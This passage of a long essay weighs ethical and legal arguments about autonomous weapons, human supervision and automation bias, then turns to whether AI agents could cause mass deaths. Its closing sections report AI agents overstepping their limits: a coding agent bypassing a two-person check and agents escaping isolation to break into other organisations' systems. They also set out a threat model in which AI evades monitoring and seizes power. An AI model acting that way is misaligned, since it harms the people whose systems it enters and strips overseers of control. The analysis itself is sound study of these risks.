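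This is a problem for the first step of the dignity argument. If the killer only has to be *able* to understand the value of a life, a hateful murderer meets the requirement, and the victim gains little from an ability that the murderer ignored. If the killer has to think about that value, a lot of ordinary killing in war fails the test too, including any bombing that an officer approves after a 20-second check. Supporters can reply that the murderer wrongs his victim in a different way, and that this doesn't make killing by machine acceptable. But they still have to explain why being killed by a machine that can't care about the victim is as bad as being killed by a person out of hatred.

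In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller that it matters that machines have no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that they never explain how this would make war more violent. He considers it ethically problematic to reject weapons that would kill fewer civilians and cause less unnecessary suffering among combatants. He would require a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon to prove, for each combat situation, that the weapon can comply with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers.

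Heller also complains that his prediction about machines is falsifiable while his critics' view isn't. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a moral principle, such as the principle that states must not torture, makes no predictions that casualty figures could refute. But people who hold such a principle should admit that following it may lead to more deaths.

The potential victims might not want to accept a higher risk of death just so that a human makes the decision to kill. Suppose each resident of a town has a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying if soldiers attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance if machines do. Many residents would presumably choose the machines. If the dignity at stake is theirs, it seems odd to protect it by doubling their risk of death against their will.

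The law does sometimes protect dignity against a person's own wishes. In 2002 the Human Rights Committee rejected a complaint by Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism who wanted to keep working in shows where people threw him for entertainment. The Committee accepted that concern for human dignity could help to justify the ban on these shows. But Wackenheim lost a job because of the ban, whereas the residents might lose their lives. The residents' preference also doesn't settle the question for enemy soldiers, because machines that spare more civilians might kill more soldiers.

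Part of Heyns's case is a claim about future deaths. He notes that the leaders who had personally made the central military decisions of the world wars later founded the United Nations, and that nearly 70 years had passed without another global war. He fears that people will lose this kind of restraint if they stop feeling responsible for killing. The history is weak evidence for this. Leaders also founded the League of Nations after the First World War, and the Second World War began about 20 years later. Nuclear weapons may explain much of the peace that followed.

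The philosopher Linda Eggert's version of the objection, from her work on "autonomised harming", avoids some of these problems. She asks what people owe one another when they decide whether to delegate. She argues that a responsible agent can recognise moral considerations, weigh them against each other and care about getting the answer right. Societies don't appoint psychopaths as criminal court judges, and in her view they also have a duty not to entrust moral decisions to machines that can't want to do the right thing.

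Eggert argues that the people who delegate the decision commit the wrong, so it doesn't matter that a bomb understands nothing. She treats the machine's lack of moral concern as one reason against delegation, which might have to be weighed against others. A large enough reduction in deaths could outweigh it, so her argument doesn't show that autonomous killing is wrong regardless of how many deaths it prevents.

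### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has made no mistake about what they are doing. Perhaps it has calculated that prisoners cost too much to guard, or wants revenge for the destruction of other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument is roughly as follows:

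1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Nobody can fairly hold the programmers, the commander or the machine responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon decides to do.
3. There are no other plausible candidates.
4. It is therefore wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He argues that an army treats its enemies like vermin if nobody answers for the deaths it causes, and that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also makes the practical point that courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify who was responsible.

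For the second step, he considers each candidate in turn. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target. If it also learns from experience, it may do things they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander's orders influence the machine but don't determine what it does. The machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. If it could, people should care about its destruction as much as about a soldier's death, and they would have little reason to send it instead of a soldier.

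Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child can make enough decisions that the adult in charge isn't fully in control, but doesn't understand enough to bear the blame. One could hold the commander responsible anyway, but Sparrow thinks this risks punishing officers for things they couldn't control.

Sparrow's conclusion covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, its commander may be responsible, like an officer whose artillery shells sometimes land in the wrong place. The responsibility gap arises when the machine chooses in a stronger sense, for reasons that come from its own goals. He doesn't claim that such weapons existed in 2007. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher has no motive of its own, so it is much closer to a badly aimed shell than to the vengeful aircraft.

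Some critics deny that a responsibility gap exists. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost all cases at least one person is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon and for what follows. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a machine's actions in advance. Relatives would then have someone to hold to account, and the burden would be less unfair because the person volunteered for it. But signing such a promise doesn't mean a general intended a massacre, so it couldn't make him guilty of one.

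Eggert questions how much the gap should matter if the machine saves lives. Suppose one way of fighting kills 100 civilians and leaves someone to punish for each wrongful death, while another kills 50 and leaves nobody to punish. She sees value in being able to put wrongs right, but thinks preferring more wrongful deaths just to have someone to hold responsible would be "fetishistic". She leaves open how much weight accountability deserves, and points out that victims can be owed compensation even when nobody is morally to blame.

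### One strike and three kinds of responsibility

Moral blame, criminal guilt and state responsibility are easy to confuse because they often involve the same people. Moral blame depends on whether someone acted badly. Criminal guilt requires proof that an individual committed a defined crime, usually with a particular state of mind. A state is responsible if it broke an international obligation through conduct that counts as its own, such as that of its armed forces.

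In an invented example, a drone attacks a tractor in a farming district during a war and kills a farmer and his two children. The army had been looking for rocket launchers. The table shows how the answers change with the drone's degree of autonomy.

| How the drone came to attack | Who deserves moral blame? | Is anyone guilty of a crime? | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot saw the tractor on video and fired | The pilot, if careless or malicious | Yes, if the pilot knew they were civilians | Yes, if the attack broke the law |
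| The drone proposed the target and an officer had five seconds to object | The officer, or whoever allowed only five seconds | Possibly, but knowledge is harder to prove | As above |
| The drone searched alone for three hours within limits set by a commander | The commander or the officials who approved it, if they ignored known dangers | Probably only if someone expected or wanted it to hit civilians | As above, but harder to prove without records |
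| The drone had developed a goal that nobody predicted | Perhaps nobody, unless it was reckless to launch it | Very unlikely | Open to dispute |

When a machine decides to kill, the first difficulty is holding a person criminally responsible. International criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness and national laws may punish gross negligence. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this rule is hard to apply to a machine because a machine can't commit a crime. Heyns adds that commanders may not understand a robot's programming well enough for a court to convict them.

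Having a human make the decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished either. The US military knew who had carried out the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, and decided that December to discipline nobody. Armies already hold few people to account for mistakes, so autonomy may remove less accountability than Sparrow's argument implies.

Designers could have to pay compensation even where no one is guilty of a crime. Under strict product liability, a victim has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Heyns notes that these laws remain largely untested for robots and that no single person may understand how all of a robot's parts interact. He adds that victims would often have to sue in a foreign country without the money to do so. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, describes serious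 obstacles in both criminal and civil law. Accountability is even harder to establish when the error occurred during training, years before the strike that killed someone. Responsible Statecraft reports that Laurie Blank of Emory University calls this "temporal accountability collapse."

State responsibility is the kind of responsibility that autonomy weakens least, because it doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. The state chose the drone, launched it and benefited from it, whatever the software did. For this reason, Heyns suggests relying more on state responsibility.

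An honest and reasonable mistake may not break humanitarian law, and the Human Rights Committee's definition of a deprivation of life excludes deaths that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. A state might argue that nobody could have foreseen the drone's new goal. That defence would be weak if officials knew the drone could develop new goals, because they could then have foreseen some disaster, even if not this one.

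### When nobody can explain a death

The duty to investigate is a legal counterpart to Sparrow's claim that relatives are owed an answer. It covers any potentially unlawful death, so a state can breach the right to life by failing to investigate a killing, even if the killing turns out to have been lawful.

Eggert gives an example in which whether an attack was justified depends on the reason for it, even though the wreckage might look the same either way. An autonomous weapon destroys an arms factory and kills civilians nearby. The attack may have been justified if the weapon was aiming at the factory and the expected civilian deaths were proportionate, but not if a fault or a hacker made it aim at the civilians and the factory happened to be in the way.

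When a person decides to kill, investigators can ask what that person believed. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, and many civilians died. German prosecutors closed the case because he had believed that only insurgents were present. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that the investigation met the requirements of Article 2. The prosecutors had the colonel's account and could compare it with other evidence, such as recorded radio traffic. If a drone had picked the tankers by itself, investigators would have had no belief to examine.

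Investigators would instead need other records, including what the drone's sensors detected, how it classified each object and with what confidence, which version of the software it was running, what limits the commander had set, and what the commander knew about its past mistakes. With the exact software and sensor data, they could rerun the drone's decision with one detail changed, which they can't do with a soldier's. For example, they could remove the tractor's trailer from the image to see whether the drone would still have fired, without having to understand every calculation in the software.

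Good records could make an autonomous weapon easier to investigate than a human being. After the crash in Tempe, investigators reconstructed, to a fraction of a second, what Uber's software had done, while the operator's account of what she was doing conflicted with the police evidence. Heyns suggested that states should allow such weapons only if they carry recording devices, and should have to review the footage after every lethal use, regardless of who died.

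A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its own recorder, and the drones that investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike had no antennas for contact with an operator. The lack of a radio link protects a drone from jamming, but it also prevents the drone from sending back a record of the attack. The army that launches one may therefore know little more about its final decision than the victims' families do. The army could reduce the problem by keeping an exact copy of the software and launch settings, sending a second drone to film the attack, and examining the site if it can reach it.

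The duty to investigate requires a serious attempt, so a state doesn't automatically breach it by failing to find an explanation. War can make evidence impossible to collect. But a state that bought a weapon without a recorder and kept no copy of its software would have trouble blaming the conditions of war, because its own choices before the death made the investigation likely to fail.

### What depends on the degree of autonomy

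The duty to investigate applies whether a pilot, a landmine or a drone searching for targets caused the death, and states remain answerable for their forces' use of all three. Autonomy changes the evidence a state has to prepare in advance, because a pilot can explain a decision afterwards, but nobody can recover what a drone detected if it never recorded or transmitted the data.

The dignity argument depends on which task people hand over to the machine. It applies to any weapon that selects people to kill, even if it runs for only ten seconds, but has little force against a drone that flies itself all day while a person makes each decision to fire. The wrong doesn't increase with the machine's intelligence, since a landmine violates the principle as much as a sophisticated robot does.

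Sparrow's argument leaves nobody to blame only when a machine has the highest degree of autonomy and acts on its own goals. The weapons in the known cases from Libya and Ukraine don't appear to fit that description. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes are inevitable, and points out that many states plan to combine people with machines rather than replace them.

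Responsibility can still be unclear when a human makes the final decision but relies on a machine. Sparrow notes that a version of his problem arises when a fighter pilot relies on a computer to identify the enemy. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear how much blame the pilot deserves. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* therefore proposes asking whether using a technology makes anyone in the organisation more or less likely to answer for the harm, regardless of whether the technology is autonomous. By that test, an advisory system whose users approve hundreds of names a day could be worse than an autonomous missile that one named officer launched at one radar.

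## When does human control reduce the danger?

Human control saves lives when people prevent more fatal mistakes than they cause. An officer who approves hundreds of names a day as targets may prevent very few mistakes. An engineer may prevent many more by programming a missile to search only an area of sea far from any shipping lane, even without monitoring its flight.

### Limits, intervention and review

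People can control a system before, during or after its use. Each kind of control changes different terms of the earlier formula for expected deaths, D = N × p × (1 − c) × s, where N is the number of decisions, p the error rate, c the share of errors caught and s the deaths per uncaught error.

| Kind of control | Examples | Terms it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Where and for how long a system may run, what it may target, which tests it must pass | N, p and s |
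| Intervention during use | Approving, vetoing or stopping an action | c |
| Review afterwards | Investigating accidents and near misses, correcting the software, withdrawing the system | p in later decisions, and N if the owner withdraws the system |

Limits can greatly reduce the danger because their effects multiply. If a company halves the number of trips its delivery robots make, halves their error rate by keeping them off difficult streets, and halves the deaths per error by lowering their top speed, expected deaths fall to an eighth. A supervisor who had been catching 80 per cent of the errors would have to catch 97.5 per cent to achieve the same reduction. The drawback is that the company also makes half as many deliveries.

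Review after an accident can't help the people who died in it. Its value depends on how many decisions the system makes before somebody finds the fault. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day will make another 300,000 during a month-long investigation unless its owner suspends it.

### When people overrule a machine that was right

The formula leaves out the mistakes that supervisors add. Let f be the chance that a person wrongly overrides a correct decision. With a supervisor, the share of decisions that end badly is:

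p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f

The first part is the errors that the supervisor misses, and the second is the correct decisions that the supervisor spoils. If both cost the same, supervision helps only when:

p × c > (1 − p) × f

Suppose the supervisor catches 80 per cent of dangerous errors. If the machine errs in 1 per cent of its decisions, supervision reduces the danger only if f, the share of correct decisions the supervisor wrongly overrides, stays below 0.81 per cent. If the machine errs in only 0.1 per cent, f must stay below 0.08 per cent, or about one wrong override in every 1,250 correct decisions.

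Few people are that restrained. A supervisor who wrongly overrides one correct decision in 200 would add about 50 errors over 10,000 decisions by either machine. With the weaker machine, the supervisor would also prevent 80 errors, so the total would fall from 100 to about 70. With the better machine, the supervisor would prevent only 8, so the total would rise from 10 to about 52. The supervisor is equally skilled in both cases, but the better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly override.

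Telling supervisors to be more careful doesn't solve this, because c and f tend to rise together. A supervisor who stops the machine at every doubt will catch more errors but also interrupt more correct actions. If a supervisor pressed the stop button at random, c and f would be equal, and supervision would help only if the machine was wrong more than half the time.

But the two mistakes seldom do equal harm. If a wrong override does k times as much harm as a missed error, supervision helps when p × c is greater than k × (1 − p) × f. An officer who wrongly calls off an attack on a parked lorry has usually lost an opportunity that may come again, so k is small. With the better machine, even an officer who wrongly overrode 5 per cent of correct attacks would do more good than harm if each wrong override did less than about a sixtieth as much harm as a wrongful attack. However, an officer who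 wrongly calls off the interception of an incoming missile may let it hit a crowded barracks. In that case k could be 1 or higher, and a supervisor who overrides the machine too readily would be dangerous.

### How often do people accept bad advice?

Automation bias lowers c, because people who trust a machine too readily let its errors through. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had up to ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random.

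In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew least about AI changed their answer after getting its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so their results show how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

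In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent. These estimates adjust for differences such as age and practice scores.

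The cadets may have caught fewer than 92 per cent of the AI's errors, because a cadet whose own first answer matched the bad advice had nothing to change and so didn't count as following it. They also had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, which probably made them harder to mislead than an analyst who starts from a machine's list of suspects.

The two groups failed to follow correct advice almost equally often, in about 45 per cent of all trials. This similarity suggests that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice didn't make them better at accepting good advice. The 45 per cent figure isn't an estimate of f either, because it counts people who kept their first answer.

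West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decisions. Kahn and colleagues think this may explain the difference, but their study can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task, and people who can't do a task are unlikely to notice when a machine does it badly. In practice rounds with two possible answers, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public sample 52 per cent, hardly better than chance.

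More accurate machines may make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, c falls as p falls, and the supervisor of a very accurate machine fails the override condition because both are low.

### Does a person plus a machine beat either alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The team may still do better than the person alone, which is the relevant comparison if the law or the public would never accept the machine by itself. But if the machine is better than the person and could work alone, adding a person who makes the results worse may lead to more deaths.

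Full manual control isn't necessarily the safest choice. In an experiment described in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified targets less accurately when they worked manually than when they approved a software agent's actions or could veto them.

These averages are a poor guide to the rare moments when a machine fails and a person has to take over. Researchers have studied such moments by giving people different amounts of automation for the same job and then making the automation fail. Across 18 experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged about 0.5 while the machine worked properly and about −0.3 when people had to take over. More automation also left people less aware of what was going on. The harm was most likely when the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do.

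A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people managed simulated air traffic with software that sometimes missed aircraft on conflicting paths. People with less automated help resolved the missed conflicts faster.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable. Their caution is fair, since laboratory volunteers differ from controllers with twenty years' experience. But the pattern matches the Tempe crash, in which the operator's attention lapsed after dozens of uneventful trips. The pattern also means a designer can't assume c will stay the same when a system takes over another function.

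### Losing the skill to take over

Relying on a machine for months or years might also weaken the skills a supervisor needs. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to die of bowel cancer later, so a loss of skill could lead to more deaths.

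*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so differences in the kind of patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

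A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then to 36.3 per cent without it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the less experienced group's odds of finding a growth were about the same at the end as at the beginning.

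The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a moderate loss of skill would fit both. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish estimate was a 31 per cent fall, with a plausible range of 11 to 47 per cent. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. Skill loss after a few months is possible but unproven, and neither study shows what happens to doctors who have used the software for ten years or trained with it from the start.

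### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found several causes. The equipment that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves by radio worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Poor data links isolated the batteries, so crews had little other information to check against. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and said the battery crew had fired in perceived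 self-defence under existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. They shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but if we count just the nine missiles and the two aircraft, 18 per cent of the targets were friendly. That share was high because real targets were so rare, as with the drone searching a town.

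The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, but this alone might not have helped much. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills operators need to keep track of aircraft "atrophy". More control could also have led to more deaths, because an operator who hesitated over a real missile might have let it kill many more than three people. The board judged that Patriot had definitely stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them killed anyone.

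The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which avoid this trade-off. This limit is set beforehand, so it could protect friendly pilots without requiring anyone to make a better decision in seconds.

The case also shows the limits of review. The military had only eleven days between the two fatal shootdowns, too little time to find and correct the faults behind the first. Even the board's inquiry, which ended in 2004, often lacked the data to establish the exact causes.

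### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The crew had mistaken the airliner, which was climbing in a civilian air corridor, for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. They had misinterpreted data on its altitude, speed and bearing from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*).

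The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and its sensor data were accurate. A sailor reported an F-14 after detecting a military identification code. The code may have come from another aircraft, because he had pointed his equipment at the airport where the airliner took off, and the equipment didn't follow the airliner automatically.

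Another sailor then reported that the plane was descending, although it was above 13,000 feet and climbing. Three others agreed, but the investigation couldn't establish that they had reached this conclusion independently. Twenty to 30 seconds after that first report, the captain decided to fire. He had known about the aircraft for less than five minutes. During that time his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns jammed, and the plane did not answer repeated warnings.

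Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the mistake about altitude had been decisive. He thought the captain had acted reasonably and that Iran bore most of the responsibility. Crowe was judging his own armed forces, so his view of the blame deserves some scepticism. But he also recommended that senior officers confirm important reports, such as a loss of altitude, and that the Navy consider making the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

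Kahn and colleagues describe the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its answer. The official investigation contradicts this, because Crowe wrote that Aegis couldn't identify a type of aircraft and that people had to make that judgement. The crew drew the wrong conclusion from the correct measurements Aegis supplied.

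People were therefore already making the judgements that mattered, and giving them more formal authority would have changed nothing, but a second opinion might have made a difference. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a secondary account, the crew of the USS Sides, a nearby American ship, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

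### What a supervisor needs

These cases and experiments suggest six conditions for intervention to work. The most obvious is enough time. A person has to notice a problem, understand it and act, and the machine then has to respond. If that takes three seconds, a car travelling at 45 miles an hour covers about 60 metres in the meantime. The Tempe operator looked up about one second before the crash.

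Supervisors also need information that is independent of the machine's conclusion. If a screen shows only "enemy missile", the operator can only agree or guess. A separate sensor, a call to another unit or the raw data can reveal an error. Supervisors also need to judge independently of each other, because four sailors who repeat the same misreading provide little more of a check than one.

Competence means being able to do the task well enough to recognise a bad answer, and knowing how reliable the machine is. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested as when they said it was still being tested. In the public sample, the description made almost no difference. Supervisors may need regular practice without the machine to stay competent.

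Authority depends partly on rank and partly on what happens to people who use it. One officer on the Vincennes suggested that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody pursued the idea. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can also require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and retraining the operator won't correct it.

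Workload limits how many machines one person can supervise. Suppose ten vehicles each need a supervisor's full attention 5 per cent of the time, at random moments. The supervisor is busy about half the time on average, but two or more vehicles will need attention at once about 9 per cent of the time. With 20 vehicles, this rises to 26 per cent. If the vehicles share software, they may all need attention in the same storm, and the real figure will be higher.

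Finally, the system needs a safe state to stop in. A lift can stop between floors and a delivery robot can usually wait on the pavement, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and the Waymo that halted in a lane of US 101 created a new danger. Where stopping is dangerous, engineers have to provide a safe alternative in advance, such as an area where a drone can land.

More of one condition rarely makes up for the lack of another. An hour to decide doesn't help a supervisor who can see only the machine's conclusion, and perfect information doesn't help a junior officer whom nobody will obey. A government that knows a supervisor can't realistically intervene will also struggle to argue legally that the supervision is a reasonable measure to protect life.

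### Machines too fast to supervise

As machines get faster, armies and companies may keep a person in the loop who does nothing except agree. Kahn and colleagues cite scholars who fear that decision-support systems are turning military operators into passive recipients of a machine's output. (They also argue that reports of Lavender reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that its use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required.)

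Kahn and colleagues report that with 20 people and Maven, an AI system for finding targets, an American unit matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If the output is the same, each person is responsible for about a hundred times as much of it. In the American war against Iran in 2026, information that used to take hours or days reportedly reached commanders in minutes. They could spend the time saved checking each target more thoroughly or attacking more targets.

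The objection is largely right about approving and vetoing individual actions. If a machine must respond within half a second, nobody can usefully approve each response. But it doesn't apply to limits, because people set them at their own pace before the machine starts.

Limits work best when conditions are unlikely to change while the machine runs. Suppose a commander checks that an area is free of civilians and then activates a weapon there. If civilians enter at random, on average λ times an hour, the chance that at least one has entered after t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). If one enters every two hours on average, the chance is about 2.5 per cent after three minutes and 78 per cent after three hours. Doubling the area would roughly double λ. A short time limit over a small area can therefore protect civilians even if nobody can stop the weapon. A person who activates it over a whole city for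 an afternoon has very little control over its effects.

A ship's last-ditch defence against missiles is easier to justify than a drone that searches a town for targets, although both act faster than any supervisor could. The ship's crew can leave the system off until they expect an attack, and it fires only at fast objects coming towards the ship. Engineers can also test it against most of what it will meet. A town presents too many situations to list beforehand, so the only limit that can replace a person's judgement is one that keeps the drone out.

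People can also combine limits with selective supervision. The better machine from the earlier example, which makes 10 errors in 10,000 decisions, could refer its 500 least certain decisions to the supervisor, who catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides one correct decision in 200. If 8 of the 10 errors were among those 500 decisions, the supervisor would prevent about 6 errors and add 2 or 3. The total would fall from 10 to about 6, whereas it rose to 52 when the supervisor checked every decision.

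This requires a machine that can detect when it is likely to be wrong, but machines can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. There must also be time to wait for a human response. A car can slow down while it waits, but a system intercepting a missile can't, so its designers would have to decide beforehand what it should do when its confidence is low.

A limit protects people only if the machine can't remove it. A missile with ten minutes of fuel will stop after ten minutes, whatever its software does. Limits written in software are weaker. Amazon's coding agent, for example, bypassed the company's two-person check.

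## Could AI agents acting on their own cause deaths on a large scale?

When Amazon's coding agent got round a limit, it only took a service offline. An agent could kill people in large numbers only if its actions reached something that lives depend on, such as a hospital, a power grid or a laboratory that handles dangerous germs. Nobody has documented such a case. But in 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations without being told to, so the possibility is no longer purely hypothetical.

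### Attacks on hospitals, power and water

Cyberattacks by people already contribute to deaths. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's unexpected death during the attack. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 older patients from 2016 to 2021. Power cuts can kill more people at once. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) attributes about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the accidental blackout of August 2003.

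Criminal gangs can already break into a hospital's computers. AI autonomy would let one person attack many hospitals at the same time, because nobody would have to run each attack. Simultaneous attacks would be more dangerous than separate ones because hospitals rely on one another in an emergency.

Suppose a region has 20 equal hospitals, each 80 per cent full. It can cope with up to four closures, because the other 16 hospitals have just enough free beds for the displaced patients. If ten close at once, eight hospitals' worth of patients need beds and the remaining hospitals have room for only two, so six hospitals' worth of patients have nowhere to go. Deaths could therefore rise much faster than the number of successful attacks.

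Autonomy can also make it impossible to call off an attack. In September 2020 criminals disabled the computers of the university hospital in Düsseldorf, apparently meaning to attack the university. A woman whose ambulance had to go to another city died, but prosecutors concluded that the delay had made no difference. When the police told the attackers that they had hit a hospital, they handed over the key to unlock the system. An AI agent working without any contact with its operator couldn't receive such a message.

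Defenders have some advantages. Many power and water plants keep their control equipment apart from the internet, and staff can often run it by hand. An attacker who breaks into a company's office computers still has much more to do before they can stop its pumps. Defenders can also use AI agents to find weaknesses.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons could kill the most people, because disease can spread. This is also the risk that autonomy increases least, because a system that only answers questions could help somebody make such a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not prove that the models could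 do so.

Information may not be the main obstacle. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both money and trained scientists, and it tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons. As far as anyone knows, it killed nobody with either.

Autonomy would matter more if agents could take over practical work, such as planning a long project or operating laboratory equipment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) links to a preview of a standard for agents that operate physical devices, which the company is offering to research laboratories and manufacturers. The standard's stated purpose is safety, and laboratories that use such agents could speed up medical research. But killing on a large scale normally takes several skilled people, any of whom might refuse or go to the police. Replacing some of them with an agent would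 weaken that protection, much as an autonomous weapon can replace a soldier who might refuse an order to massacre civilians.

### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. For this to kill people on a large scale, roughly four things would have to happen:

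1. A system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want.
2. It evades the people who try to monitor it or shut it down.
3. It gains power over weapons, or over resources that people need to live.
4. It uses that power in a way that kills people, deliberately or as a side effect.

This route requires autonomy. A system that only answers questions can't carry out the second and third steps by itself, however capable it is, though it might persuade people to help.

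The steps also show why estimates of the danger differ so much. To use invented numbers, if each step has a 10 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. But a system able to evade its owners might well be able to gain power too. If the first step has a 10 per cent chance and each later step 50 per cent, the chance of all four is 1 in 80. Nobody has the data to choose between these two sets of numbers.

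### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence on the second step comes from tests of agents' hacking skills. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they bypassed both restrictions.

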